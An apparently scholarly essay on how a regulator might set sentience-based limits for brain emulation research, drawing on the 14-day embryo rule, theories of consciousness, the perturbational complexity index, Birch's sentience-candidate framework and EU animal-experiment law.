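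The comparison with speed limits is a good answer to the charge that a precise limit must be irrational, but it depends on the number being roughly right. The three Warnock committee members who rejected all embryo research thought the limit should be set at fertilisation, and the comparison gives no reason to think they were wrong.

Williams also distinguished between *reasonable* distinctions, which have a decent argument behind them, and *effective* ones, which people can in fact hold to, given their habits and the pressures on them. The distinction between a system that feels pain and one that does not is very reasonable, but it is not very effective if nobody can tell which system is which. The distinction between day 14 and day 15 is effective because a lab can easily respect it, though there is little argument for it. A sensible policy could use a reasonable argument to choose the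 region for a limit and then pick an effective point within it.

People can drift from a reasonable distinction when they judge each new case against those they have already accepted. Williams illustrated this with an example borrowed from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, Han van Meegeren's forgeries of Vermeer. Experts compared each new forgery with the accepted Vermeers, which by then included van Meegeren's earlier fakes, so his work could get steadily worse without being detected. The fakes looked dreadful only when someone compared the latest one with genuine Vermeers alone. A committee that assessed brain models one at a time could drift in the same way if it compared each new model with the last one it had approved.

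Some experimental evidence supports this. Jefferson describes a study by Adam Corner and colleagues in which people decided whether a region had enough wild animal species to deserve a special status for natural beauty. Some participants who had said no were then told that a region with a similar number had received the status, and a significant number of them changed their minds. Jefferson points out that the participants were comparing numbers of species, and moral cases are much harder to compare. The study is therefore suggestive, but it does not show that an ethics committee would behave the same way.

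A fixed number is less exposed to this kind of drift, because officials compare each project with the number and not with the previous project. Drift could still occur when a legislature decides whether to change the number. Enoch's *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* points out that people are also imperfect at judging which distinctions they are good at keeping, so nobody can be sure beforehand which ones will hold.

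### Why fourteen and not thirteen

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how people can settle on one point when many would do. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not agreed on a place or time and could not communicate. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Each person chose noon because they expected the other to, not because it is an especially good time to meet. Schelling called such answers *focal points*.

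Schelling applied the idea to limits in war. Two enemies who cannot negotiate may both refrain from using gas, because "no gas" is an obvious place to stop. Allowing some gas would leave open how much, where and against whom, and the two sides might answer differently. The limit also lasts partly because each side knows that if it crosses the line, it may not find another that both would recognise.

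The 14-day limit probably benefited from this. Fourteen days is exactly two weeks, and some committee members favoured it because they thought scientists already accepted it. Thirteen days would have been just as easy to count, but anyone proposing it would have had to explain why they hadn't chosen 14.

A focal point gets its strength from shared expectations, which need not have anything to do with ethics. People could settle on a limit of one million neurons for brain emulation because the number is round and memorable, but that is not evidence that models below it feel nothing.

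### Agreeing on a limit without agreeing why

Based on his theory, Diver expected bodies with many members and conflicting values to prefer vague wording, because it requires less agreement. The Warnock committee seems to contradict this, since its sixteen members had deep moral differences and still produced an exact number.

In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the phrase *incompletely theorized agreement* for cases in which people accept a particular result and leave the underlying theory unsettled. One person may want to protect a rare bird because it is part of God's creation, and another because birdwatchers bring money to the area. Both can vote for the same nature reserve, and they may find it easier if neither asks the other to explain. A number committed the members of the Warnock committee to less than any other wording would have. A vague limit such as "until the embryo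 acquires moral status" would have required them to discuss what moral status depends on.

In her 1985 article, Warnock hoped for something practical that everyone could consent to "whatever their mental reservations". Others have since defended the limit in similar terms. Chan (2018) argues in *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* that the rule never expressed a firm position on the embryo's moral status and was a compromise between groups with radically different views. She thinks the exact day mattered less to the rule's success than having some limit with political legitimacy, working supervision and serious penalties. Cavaliere goes further, arguing that the limit is valuable because it is a compromise, since compromise maintains public trust and respects the range of views in a democracy.

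The philosopher John Harris objected at the time to giving public feeling this much weight. Cavaliere reports that Harris argued that not every feeling is a moral one, and that feelings deserve respect only if acting on them makes the world better. His objection has some force, because a compromise among confused views may itself be confused. But a regulator that waited for the public to adopt the correct moral theory would have had no embryo law in 1990 and would still have none now.

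When people accept a limit for different reasons, their agreement gives them no basis for choosing a new one, even if it has lasted for years. Someone who accepted the 14-day limit on embryo research because an embryo can split into twins until about then has a reason to refuse day 16, when the primitive streak has normally formed, but someone who cared only about pain does not.

### Putting a price on mistakes

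A gate can fail by letting through a project that it should have stopped, which is a wrongful permission, or by stopping one that it should have let through, which is a wrongful refusal. Checking each project costs money and time as well. This gives a simple formula:

total cost = (wrongful permissions × cost of each) + (wrongful refusals × cost of each) + (reviews × cost of each)

The formula leaves out two of the costs that Diver identified. The cost of making the rule usually favours standards, while the harm done when people disobey usually favours rules, because a breach of a rule is easier to prove.

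The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 100 brain emulation projects apply for permission, and 10 of them would create a sentient subject. A wrongful permission counts as a loss of 50 and a wrongful refusal as a loss of 5, so allowing one sentient project is as bad as stopping ten harmless ones. The regulator can use a fixed limit, perhaps on neuron count, which costs 0.1 per review, allows 2 of the sentient projects and refuses 30 harmless ones. Or it can pay experts 2 per review to assess each project for sentience. The table shows the results if the experts are right 90% of the time about both kinds of project, and if they detect only 60% of the sentient ones.

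| | Fixed limit | Assessment, 90% right on both kinds | Assessment, detects 60% of sentient projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient projects allowed | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Cost, at 50 each | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| Harmless projects refused | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| Cost, at 5 each | 150 | 45 | 45 |
| Cost of 100 reviews | 10 | 200 | 200 |
| **Total** | **260** | **295** | **445** |

At 90% accuracy the experts make far fewer mistakes than the fixed limit, but their fees outweigh that advantage. Their mistakes cost 95, which leaves 165 for fees before the total reaches the fixed limit's 260, so the assessment is the better choice only if a review costs less than 1.65. If the experts detect just 60% of the sentient projects, their mistakes cost 245 and the break-even price drops to 0.15, barely more than the price of looking up a neuron count. If a review costs 2, the experts have to detect more than 97% of the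 sentient projects to do better than the fixed limit.

Higher stakes can favour expert review over a fixed limit. If a wrongful permission cost 500 instead of 50, the total cost would be 1,160 for the fixed limit and 745 for experts at 90% accuracy. Review fees would hardly matter, so the better gate would be the one that let fewer sentient projects through, and a fixed limit would do that only if the regulator set it low enough.

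Suppose the regulator lowers the neuron limit until it stops all 10 sentient projects. Wrongful permissions then add nothing to the total cost, and reviews still add 10, so the regulator could refuse up to 49 of the 90 harmless projects and still do better than before. A limit far below any plausible onset of sentience is just as arbitrary as one close to it, but its exact position matters much less, because if no sentient project is near the limit, moving it slightly changes only the number of harmless projects refused.

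The 14-day limit had this advantage for pain, since an embryo has no nerve cells at 13, 14 or 15 days. It also hardly held back research for many years. Greely points out in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* that no lab could reach the limit when it was new, and "it is easy to promise not to do something that you cannot do". In terms of the formula, there were no wrongful refusals until labs learned to keep embryos alive for nearly two weeks.

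All these calculations depend on knowing how accurate the experts are. A manufacturer can measure a pregnancy test's accuracy by waiting to see which users turn out to be pregnant, but no comparable check exists for an emulation's sentience. To measure the experts' accuracy, a regulator would need one set of emulations known to be sentient and another known not to be, and a regulator that could produce those sets would have little need for the experts. In the example, the experts' total would be 495 if they detected half of the sentient projects and 245 if they detected all of them. The fixed limit's total of 260 falls inside that range, so a regulator that knew only that the experts' accuracy lay somewhere between half and all could not say which gate had the lower total.

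This ignorance affects the fixed limit too. In practice, nobody can know how many sentient projects it would allow by mistake (the figure of 2), how many of the 100 would be sentient (assumed to be 10), or how accurate the experts are. A regulator might be able to defend a weaker claim, that a given limit is so low that on any serious view almost nothing below it could feel pain. Specialists could agree on that while disagreeing about where sentience begins, but such a limit would be workable only if some useful research fits below it.

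### Evasion, unthinking compliance and unfair results

When a limit is clear, people know exactly how close to it they may go. If a regulator capped brain models at a million neurons, a team could build one with 999,999. It could also run two halves of a larger model on separate computers that exchange signals, and register them as two projects. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) discusses schemes of this kind for getting round simple legal commands.

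Researchers can evade standards too. Warnock's scientist could satisfy a ban on causing pain by using an anaesthetic, and a lab facing a sentience test could hire an expert who believes that no software can feel. A regulator can deal with the divided brain model by counting all neurons that exchange signals as one system. It could also keep a standard in reserve against projects designed to avoid the limit, though this would make the rules less certain. Cases that the rule's drafters never imagined are harder. Chan notes that embryo-like structures grown from stem cells have no "day zero" from which to count 14 days. The labs that make them may not be evading anything, and stricter enforcement would not bring the structures under the limit, so covering them would require a new rule.

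Another objection is that people who follow a number stop thinking about why it is there. A researcher may come to feel that anything is acceptable on day 13 because the law forbids it only after day 14. This is a real risk when the limit is the only control, but the UK scheme has others. Even a project that stops on day 5 needs a licence and a reason for using human embryos. A limit also lets a committee or parliament do some of the moral reasoning in advance, when it can spend months on it without a lab waiting for an answer. This reply fails if the licensing committee approves every project under the limit.

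Fixed limits also treat some individuals unfairly. A healthy pilot of 61 loses a job because other pilots of that age are less healthy, and a lab may lose years of useful work on a model that could not feel anything. Schauer answers that officials cannot be given the power to correct these results without also gaining the power to make worse mistakes. A distinction that requires case-by-case judgement may also be abandoned altogether if it seems too hard to administer. Volokh recalls in *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* that the US Supreme Court came within one vote of ending the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test for obscenity seemed so hard to administer.

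Labs can usually bear the unfairness of a wrongful refusal. A lab that loses a project can try another design, appeal or campaign to change the limit, although patients who might have benefited also lose something. Schauer's answer is much less satisfactory when the limit wrongly allows a project. If a model just below the limit does feel pain, it gains nothing from officials having treated all models of its size alike, and it cannot appeal. The available protections are a lower limit, which means more wrongful refusals, or an additional check for signs of sentience below the limit, which again relies on a test whose accuracy nobody can measure.

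## What a threshold based on a theory of consciousness would measure

The drink-driving limit works as a threshold. It rests on the theory that alcohol impairs driving and that breath alcohol tracks blood alcohol. The measurable sign is the amount of alcohol in a breath sample, and the cut-off in England is 35 micrograms per 100 millilitres. Researchers could check the test by giving volunteers measured drinks and watching how they drove. A sentience threshold for brain emulation needs the same four parts: a theory of what makes a system sentient, a sign that an inspector can measure, a value at which the project must stop, and known cases to check the test against.

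Most of the relevant scientific theories are about *consciousness*, which means having any experience at all, such as seeing red. A model that saw red but felt nothing pleasant or painful would be conscious but not sentient. A sentience threshold based on one of these theories therefore also needs an account of what makes an experience pleasant or painful.

### What an inspector would look for

Suppose a lab applies to run a faithful emulation of an adult mouse's whole brain on ordinary servers, connected to a simulated body. The inspector will examine different things depending on which theory of consciousness the regulator has adopted.

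*Recurrent processing theory* locates visual experience in feedback within the sensory cortex, where later visual areas send signals back to the early areas that feed them. As Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) note in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, this allows a sight to be conscious even if the rest of the brain has no access to it. The inspector would look for active feedback loops. The mouse emulation would have them, but so would a good model of the visual cortex alone. Under this theory, a conscious subject could therefore exist long before anyone emulated a whole brain, though it would probably see without suffering.

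*Global workspace theory* holds that many specialised processes compete for entry to a central workspace, and whatever gets in becomes available to memory, movement, evaluation and other systems. Jonathan Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, stresses that the workspace must also broadcast back to the systems that feed it. To look for a workspace, an inspector could silence groups of model neurons in turn and check whether losing any one group cuts many systems off from the same information. The size of the model would hardly matter. Birch belonged to a working group that found "no obvious technical barriers" to building a minimal workspace in software, so the regulator might have to stop a tiny program with a workspace and allow a huge brain model without one.

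According to *higher-order theories*, a mental state is conscious when another part of the mind represents it. In the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's version, a monitoring unit sorts sensory signals into reliable signs of the outside world, products of imagination, and noise. This sorting is easy to program, and Lau accepts that some very simple programs and robots may be conscious. But he also requires the results to guide a rational agent with beliefs and plans, which is much harder to check for. Birch adds that a sentient system would have to monitor its evaluations as well as its perceptions. Some other higher-order theorists link consciousness to the granular prefrontal cortex, which primates have and mice lack. A regulator who agreed with them would allow the mouse emulation but stop a monkey emulation.

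*Midbrain theories* bear more directly on suffering. The neuroscientist Björn Merker places the core of consciousness in the upper brainstem and neighbouring regions, which combine a map of the body, the actions open to it and a ranking of its needs. An inspector would check whether the model includes these regions and whether, for example, hunger and injury compete to control its movements. A model of the cortex alone would fall below the threshold, but a fly model might cross it, because insects have a structure called the central complex that Birch thinks may do a similar job.

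Some scientists and philosophers hold that consciousness requires biology. *Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, attributes to the neuroscientist Anil Seth the view that only an organic, living substrate can support consciousness. Under a threshold based on this view, the inspector would check what the system is made of. Simulated cells do not keep themselves alive, so the threshold would allow every emulation on a server, however much it seemed to suffer.

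Under a threshold based on *integrated information theory*, the inspector would examine the servers and ignore the model running on them. The table shows the likely verdict on three projects, assuming each model is faithful and runs on ordinary computers.

| Theory | Mouse visual cortex alone | Whole adult fly brain | Whole mouse brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | Allow, unless seeing without feeling counts | Unclear, since flies have no cortex | Stop |
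| Global workspace | Allow | Depends on whether flies have a workspace | Stop, if mice have a workspace |
| Higher-order | Allow | Probably allow | Disputed |
| Midbrain | Allow | Stop, if the central complex does the midbrain's job | Stop |
| Integrated information | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Consciousness requires biology | Allow | Allow | Allow |

### Examining the chip and ignoring the model

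Supporters of integrated information theory hold that consciousness is a physical system's power to affect itself. To measure it, a researcher would take a set of physical units, such as neurons or transistors, and work out how strongly the set's present state constrains its own past and future. The researcher would then try every way of dividing the set and find the division that changes these constraints least. If even that division changes them a lot, the units form a real whole. Supporters call the size of that change *phi*, and they hold that among overlapping sets, only the one with the most phi is conscious.

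Nobody can carry out this calculation for a brain or a computer. Even a roundworm's 300 neurons form 2³⁰⁰ possible sets, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Researchers therefore calculate phi for toy systems and draw conclusions from the results. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three tiny devices that could each open a tollgate after the eighth coin. The devices behave identically, but they are wired differently and contain different amounts of integrated structure.

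Giulio Tononi, who devised the theory, and Christof Koch applied this reasoning to brain simulations in *Consciousness* (2014). They argued that simulating a brain does not make a computer any more conscious, just as simulating a giant star does not make it bend space-time around itself. The hardware is real, but each of its circuit elements connects to only a few others, so they suspected that it would break up into many tiny systems, each with very little phi. Changing the program would not change this. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues analyzed a simple computer that perfectly simulated a small network. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), the computer's causal structure was fundamentally different from the network's.

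The theory does allow some machines to be conscious, however. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very like a natural one would be conscious. Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* points out that, on this theory, engineers could easily design AI systems with very high degrees of consciousness. If a lab moved its mouse emulation from ordinary servers to chips whose physical parts connected to each other as neurons do, the result could change from "allow" to "stop" without any change in the mouse's behaviour.

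*Functionalists* give nearly the opposite verdict. They accept the argument that a copy of a brain's causal pattern feels what the brain would feel, whatever it runs on. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, defend a version of this view that requires the computer to have internal states of its own that affect one another as the brain's states do. Matching behaviour is not enough for them, since an enormous lookup table could store the right response to every possible history of inputs without doing anything that resembles thinking. An inspector could test for the required organisation by disturbing parts of the emulation and comparing the effects with those in a real brain. Kanai and Ma conclude that if consciousness depends on this kind of organisation, any machine that has it is conscious. They add that anyone who denies that a simulation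 is conscious should be able to identify what it lacks.

Supporters of integrated information theory can argue that a brain emulation lacks the right physical causes. Murray Shanahan challenges this argument in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), using variations on an old thought experiment. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that do the same job, until a computer has taken over all the neurons' functions. The person behaves normally throughout and keeps reporting that nothing has changed. Under integrated information theory, however, the person's experience must shrink or vanish during the process. This result is uncomfortable for the theory but does not contradict it, because the theory does not imply that reports would track experience in such a machine. Carrying out the surgery would not settle the disagreement, since both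 sides expect the same reports.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) concludes that assessments of AI consciousness will have to be probabilistic for the foreseeable future. Suppose a regulator is 70% confident that no ordinary computer can feel anything, and 30% confident that the mouse emulation can. If it allowed the emulation, it would be accepting a 30% chance of creating a mouse that can suffer, even though it thinks the emulation probably feels nothing. The weakness of this approach is that the percentages come from judgement, and another regulator could defend 5% or 60% instead of 30%.

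### A test that both theories partly failed

The best attempt to decide between workspace theory and integrated information theory was an *adversarial collaboration*, a study that rival researchers design together after agreeing which results would count against each side. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The study included 256 people: 120 in brain scanners, 102 with sensors that measure the brain's magnetic fields, and 34 epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data.

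The participants viewed faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each, and watched for a few rare targets. Most of the pictures required no response, so the researchers could study brain activity linked to seeing a picture with less interference from activity linked to responding to it.

Workspace theorists predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared, since the person's experience changes both times. Of 655 electrodes there, 123 responded to pictures appearing, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. The same analysis found such pairs in visual areas, so the method could detect them. The prefrontal cortex also carried information about whether a picture showed a face or an object, but little or none about which way a face was turned, although the participants could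 see that.

Supporters of integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronised for as long as a picture was visible. Activity lasted as predicted at 25 of 657 electrodes, which was enough to pass the agreed test. But the synchronisation was brief and occurred at lower frequencies than the theory required, which the team considered the most direct challenge to the theory. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered for this test, which partly excuses the failure. Workspace theory failed its own agreed test of connections between regions, though a different, exploratory measure gave results that fitted it.

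A regulator can learn little about emulations from these failures. The experiment tested claims about where and when activity occurs in human brains, and Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could revise those claims and keep the mathematical or computational core. Whether an emulation counts as conscious under a theory depends on that core. Every participant was awake, conscious and made of living cells, so the recordings could not show whether a computer doing the same things would feel anything. Even if integrated information theory were completely refuted, the biological view would still provide a reason to allow the mouse emulation.

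Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige later examined 57 experiments from 30 publications that bear on theories of consciousness. By their main criteria, none of the experiments on the contents of consciousness studied pleasant or unpleasant experience, and their most generous count found only six that did. A sentience threshold needs a theory of suffering, but researchers have mostly tested theories about vision. In February 2026, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues published a *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* in monkeys and mice, which at least brings the work closer to the animals that labs hope to emulate.

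### Measuring the echo of a pulse

Researchers developed the *perturbational complexity index* to help find consciousness in brain-injured patients who cannot respond. It is the nearest thing to a breathalyser for consciousness, with a single number and a published cut-off. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* describes the main steps of the calculation, which work roughly like this:

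1. A magnetic coil on the scalp sends a brief pulse into one part of the brain.
2. Electrodes on the scalp record the response for about 300 milliseconds.
3. A computer estimates where in the cortex the activity occurred and fills in a grid, with a row for each place and a column for each moment. It enters 1 where the pulse had a clear effect and 0 elsewhere.
4. A compression program, of the same family as those that make zip files, counts the distinct patterns it needs to describe the grid.
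5. The researchers divide that count by the number they would expect from a random grid of the same size with the same share of 1s. They repeat the procedure at several places on the scalp and keep the highest result.

*Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* gives the formula for the last division:

index = patterns found ÷ (L × H ÷ log₂ L)

L is the number of cells in the grid. H measures how unpredictable a cell is, from 0 if all cells are the same to 1 if half of them are 1s. In a hypothetical grid of 1,048,576 cells, a tenth of them 1s, log₂ L is 20 and H is about 0.47, so a random grid would need about 24,600 patterns. The index is 0.40 if the program finds 9,800 patterns and 0.20 if it finds 4,900.

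In deep sleep, the pulse tends to set off a simple wave, which compresses well and gives a low score. In a waking brain, regions respond differently and affect one another, so the grid is harder to compress. A high score requires activity that is widespread and varied.

Silvia Casarotto and colleagues established the cut-off of 0.31 in 2016. They tested 150 people, including healthy volunteers and brain-injured patients who could communicate, in states that ranged from wakefulness and dreaming to deep sleep and anaesthesia. These people could say, then or after waking, whether they had experienced anything. The cut-off separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions without error. The team then tested 81 patients who could not communicate. Scores were above the cut-off in 36 of the 38 whom doctors had classed as minimally conscious and in 9 of the 43 classed as vegetative. Those nine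 may well have been conscious, but the team could not confirm this by asking them.

The test is demanding to run in hospitals. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* notes that it needs at least 60 electrodes and complex statistics, though a faster variant performs nearly as well. Running it on an emulation would be easier, because modellers could excite any simulated region and record all the others exactly.

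It is much less clear what the score would mean. *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity* reports a version of the index calculated on computer models of individual people's brains, each with 90 regions. Models of healthy people scored 130 on average, models of minimally conscious patients 122 and models of unresponsive patients 116, and the groups overlapped a great deal. These scores are on a different scale, so the 0.31 cut-off does not apply to them. More importantly, they reflect the condition of the person whose brain the researchers modelled. Hardly anyone would conclude that a 90-region model of a healthy person is more conscious than one of a patient.

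Integrated information theory partly inspired the index, but its supporters would have to reject a high score from an emulation on an ordinary computer as evidence of consciousness. The theory applies to the physical machine, whereas the score would describe the simulated brain. The inspector would have to send the pulse through the chip for the result to be relevant to the theory.

### Scoring a system against several theories

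Another approach is to draw on several theories, as Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues did in 2023 when they listed 14 indicators, features that would make an AI system more likely to be conscious if one of the leading theories were right. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) lists the theories as recurrent processing, global workspace, higher-order theories, predictive processing (the brain constantly predicts its own inputs) and attention schema theory (the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention). The indicators include feedback loops in the parts that handle input, a workspace of limited capacity, and a mechanism that separates reliable perceptions from noise. Others concern agency and having a body.

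To use the list, assessors look at how the system works and judge whether each feature is present. They pay little attention to what the system says about itself, because a language model can learn to talk about feelings from human writing. In 2023 the group found no existing AI system with more than a few of the features. But according to *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), the group thought engineers could build most of the features with the techniques available at the time.

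*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) explains that in the latest version of the list, from 2025, the group recommends using the indicators to update *credences*, or degrees of belief. The list therefore does not produce a pass or a fail. Suppose an assessor starts out 5% confident that a system is conscious, or odds of 1 to 19. The assessor finds a workspace and thinks that conscious systems are three times as likely as unconscious ones to have one. The odds rise to 3 to 19, or about 14%. A second assessor who is sure that software cannot feel anything sees the same workspace and stays at zero. If the regulator stops projects at 10%, the outcome depends on which assessor reviews the project.

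A regulator could specify in advance how much each indicator counts. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) takes a step toward this by grouping indicators into five dimensions that matter for welfare and attaching protective duties to them, some of which start at a threshold. But the 14 indicators rest on the working assumption that the right computations are enough for consciousness, so they leave out integrated information theory and the biological view. They were also not designed to detect suffering specifically, though *From cacophony to hierarchy* describes a 2024 catalogue by Campero of indicators for experiences that feel good or bad.

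This method can overcount the evidence when applied to emulations. In an AI system designed from scratch, a workspace and a self-monitoring unit might count as two pieces of evidence. But a faithful emulation has every relevant feature of the original brain because it is a copy. An assessor who raised the odds of consciousness separately for each of the 14 indicators would be counting the same fact, that the copy is good, up to 14 times.

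### Why an emulation's behaviour proves so little

By definition, a whole-brain emulation behaves as the original brain would. If a mouse licks an injured paw, a faithful emulation in a simulated body will lick its simulated paw. If a person says that a burn hurts, an emulation of that person will say so too. An accurate copy will behave this way whether or not it feels anything.

The licking is good evidence of pain in a living mouse, partly because mice share so much biology and evolutionary history with humans. But an emulation licks because the modellers copied the circuits that make mice lick. Functionalists and people who think feeling requires living cells both expect this, so the licking gives neither side a reason to change its mind.

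The complexity index and the indicator list both measure how faithful an emulation is. A good emulation will respond to a pulse as the original brain would, and it will have the same workspace if the original had one. A regulator could usefully apply either test to find out whether a project had gone beyond a crude model, but not whether faithful emulations feel anything. No one has validated either test for that purpose, because no one has an emulation whose feelings are already known.

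Birch describes a related danger, the *gaming problem*. Engineers at Imperial College London built robotic patients that grimace when trainee doctors press too hard. A grimace is a good sign of pain in a human, but these robots grimace only because their designers programmed them to. Nobody adds the grimace separately to a faithful emulation. But many brain models are only partly faithful, and their makers train them until they behave correctly. Such training is why the simulated fly could walk under the control of a worm's wiring. An inspector should give little weight to pain behaviour that the modellers trained into the system, and more to behaviour that emerges from the copied wiring alone.

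### Acting without choosing a theory

Birch doubts that anyone will ever devise a definitive test for sentience, and he doesn't think policy should wait for one. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), he suggests asking whether a system is a *sentience candidate*, an *investigation priority* or neither, instead of asking whether it is sentient. A system is a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. An investigation priority doesn't meet this standard, but more research could plausibly make it a sentience candidate.

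He argues that if an animal is a sentience candidate, a neuron-by-neuron emulation is one too, provided it shows the same pattern of behaviour that made the animal a candidate. He concedes that sentience might depend on processes too small to affect behaviour, in which case the emulation would feel nothing, but he thinks nobody should gamble on this. In his view, a complete emulation of a roundworm would not be a candidate, because the worm is only an investigation priority, whereas adult insects and adult vertebrates are candidates.

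Most current fly models would probably not qualify. Birch's evidence for insects includes signs that they weigh risks against rewards, whereas the models mainly walk, groom and feed. A fly model that learned to avoid a place where it had met simulated injury, or that accepted some injury to reach food, would have a much stronger claim. The zebrafish is harder to judge because researchers are mapping a larva, and Birch lists adult vertebrates but calls for more investigation of larvae. The list therefore gives no clear answer for what may be the first vertebrate emulation.

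Being a sentience candidate does not give a system a right to life or automatically stop the research. It means that people who might cause the system to suffer have to consider which precautions would be *proportionate* to the risk. Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens, with experts to inform them, to decide this by applying four tests. Suppose somebody proposes that labs should need a licence to simulate injuries in fly emulations. The panel would ask:

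- **Permissible in principle:** does the licence requirement violate any value that should never be traded away?
- **Adequate:** would it reduce the risk of suffering enough?
- **Reasonably necessary:** would something less burdensome do as well, such as a limit on how many times a lab may repeat the injury?
- **Consistent:** does it fit with how the panel would treat similar risks, including those to living flies?

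The last test could be awkward because researchers in most countries need no licence to injure a real fly. The panel could conclude either that the emulation deserves no protection or that real flies deserve more.

Birch favours licences and enforceable codes of practice for work that might create artificial sentience candidates, and he wants regulation to stay ahead of the technology. He is wary of a ban because emulations might one day replace some experiments on living animals. But he warns that if emulations are sentient, unlimited experiments on them could cause an "explosion of suffering".

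### Does Birch's approach protect too much?

In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) argue that Birch's principles could demand far more than he admits. If each of the world's about 10¹⁹ insects had a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, their combined interests would outweigh humanity's more than a thousand times over. A decision-maker from another planet who took Birch's precautions literally might not give humans priority. The same arithmetic could apply to emulations, since a lab can copy a fly model as many times as its computers allow.

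Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also see no reason why caution about harming sentience candidates should always take priority. Forbidding research restricts people's freedom and may deprive patients of a treatment, and someone who worries most about those losses could also claim to be cautious. Birch, by contrast, argues that treating a sentient being as if it felt nothing usually does more harm than the opposite mistake.

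Birch argues that precautions only have to be proportionate, and that no sensible panel would sacrifice a city to save its insects. This answers the charge that his framework is extreme, but it means that nearly everything depends on what the panel considers proportionate. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong describe the standards of proportionality as "under-theorized and left to committee". They expect panels of humans to favour human interests and established habits, and they doubt that ordinary citizens can learn enough about such technical disputes. They add that people can dispute nearly every important word in the definition of a sentience candidate, including "realistic", "irresponsible" and "rich enough".

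In a 2026 commentary, the philosopher Farhan Lakhany argues that Birch cannot both stay neutral between theories and give useful guidance. Birch accepts that reasonable people can believe all living things are conscious, but his criteria exclude plants and single cells by requiring kinds of evidence that would be irrelevant if that view were true. On Lakhany's account, Birch would have to drop that requirement to stay neutral, and then every living thing would be a candidate. The legal scholar John Adenitire worries about the opposite result to the one Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong describe. He thinks a search for agreement between very different moral views will give animals only the minimum protection that everyone can accept.

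Lakhany is right that Birch's framework is not fully neutral, but it requires less agreement than a theory-based threshold. To stop the mouse emulation under global workspace theory, a regulator has to accept that theory. Under Birch's framework, the regulator only has to accept a realistic possibility that a faithful copy of a mouse's brain can suffer. People who think functionalism is probably false can still accept that, unless they are certain that feeling requires living cells.

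The framework is still a standard rather than a rule, so it would be hard to enforce as it stands. A regulator could solve part of this problem by having a panel decide once which species' emulations count as sentience candidates and publish the list. Inspectors would then need to know which species' brain the lab had copied and how faithful a copy must be for the list to apply.

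## Sentience-based limits in animal, fetal and organoid policy

For decades, lawmakers have set limits based on the capacity to suffer, mainly in laws on animal experiments and, in some American states, abortion. Scientists and ethicists have proposed similar limits for neural organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue that labs grow from stem cells.

### Mouse fetuses and fish larvae

*Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) governs animal experiments throughout the European Union and aims to spare animals avoidable pain. It protects all living non-human vertebrates, including larvae that feed independently and fetal mammals from the last third of their normal development. It also protects cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid.

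Embryo experiments must end at day 14, whereas the directive allows experiments on protected animals to go ahead with permission. In Britain, the lab, the researcher and the project must each have a licence, and a review body at the lab considers the project before the Home Office decides whether to license it. The directive also calls for officials to weigh the likely harm to the animals against the expected benefits. Labs must record how many animals they use, where they came from and what happened to them, and inspectors make some visits without warning.

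The directive protects mammalian fetuses in the last third of development because, according to its preamble, they are at greater risk of pain, and suffering then may also harm their later development. The rules can also cover an experiment on a younger fetus, if the animal will live long enough to suffer from it. For example, a lab might inject a mouse fetus with a harmful drug on day 11 of a 20-day pregnancy. If the lab kills the fetus on day 12, the fetus never becomes a protected animal, although its mother is one throughout. If the lab lets it be born and the drug is likely to cause it pain, the rules apply to the injection.

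A limit set at two thirds of pregnancy is easy to calculate, but how mature the brain is at that point varies greatly between species. Mice are born blind and helpless, with brains roughly as mature as a human fetus's in the middle of pregnancy, whereas a lamb can usually stand within an hour or so of birth. In 2005 the physiologist David Mellor and colleagues argued that fetal mammals never wake up before birth, because low oxygen and chemicals from the placenta keep them in a sleep-like state. If they are right, the limit comes too early for every species, since a fetus feels nothing at any age, and the case for protecting it rests on what happens to the animal after birth.

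Britain has moved its limit once, to a later stage of development. The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 originally protected mammals, birds and reptiles from halfway through gestation or incubation. In 2013 Britain moved the limit to two thirds of the way through to match the EU directive, although the directive allowed countries to keep stricter rules. The change seems to have been motivated more by a wish for consistency with Europe than by any discovery about fetuses.

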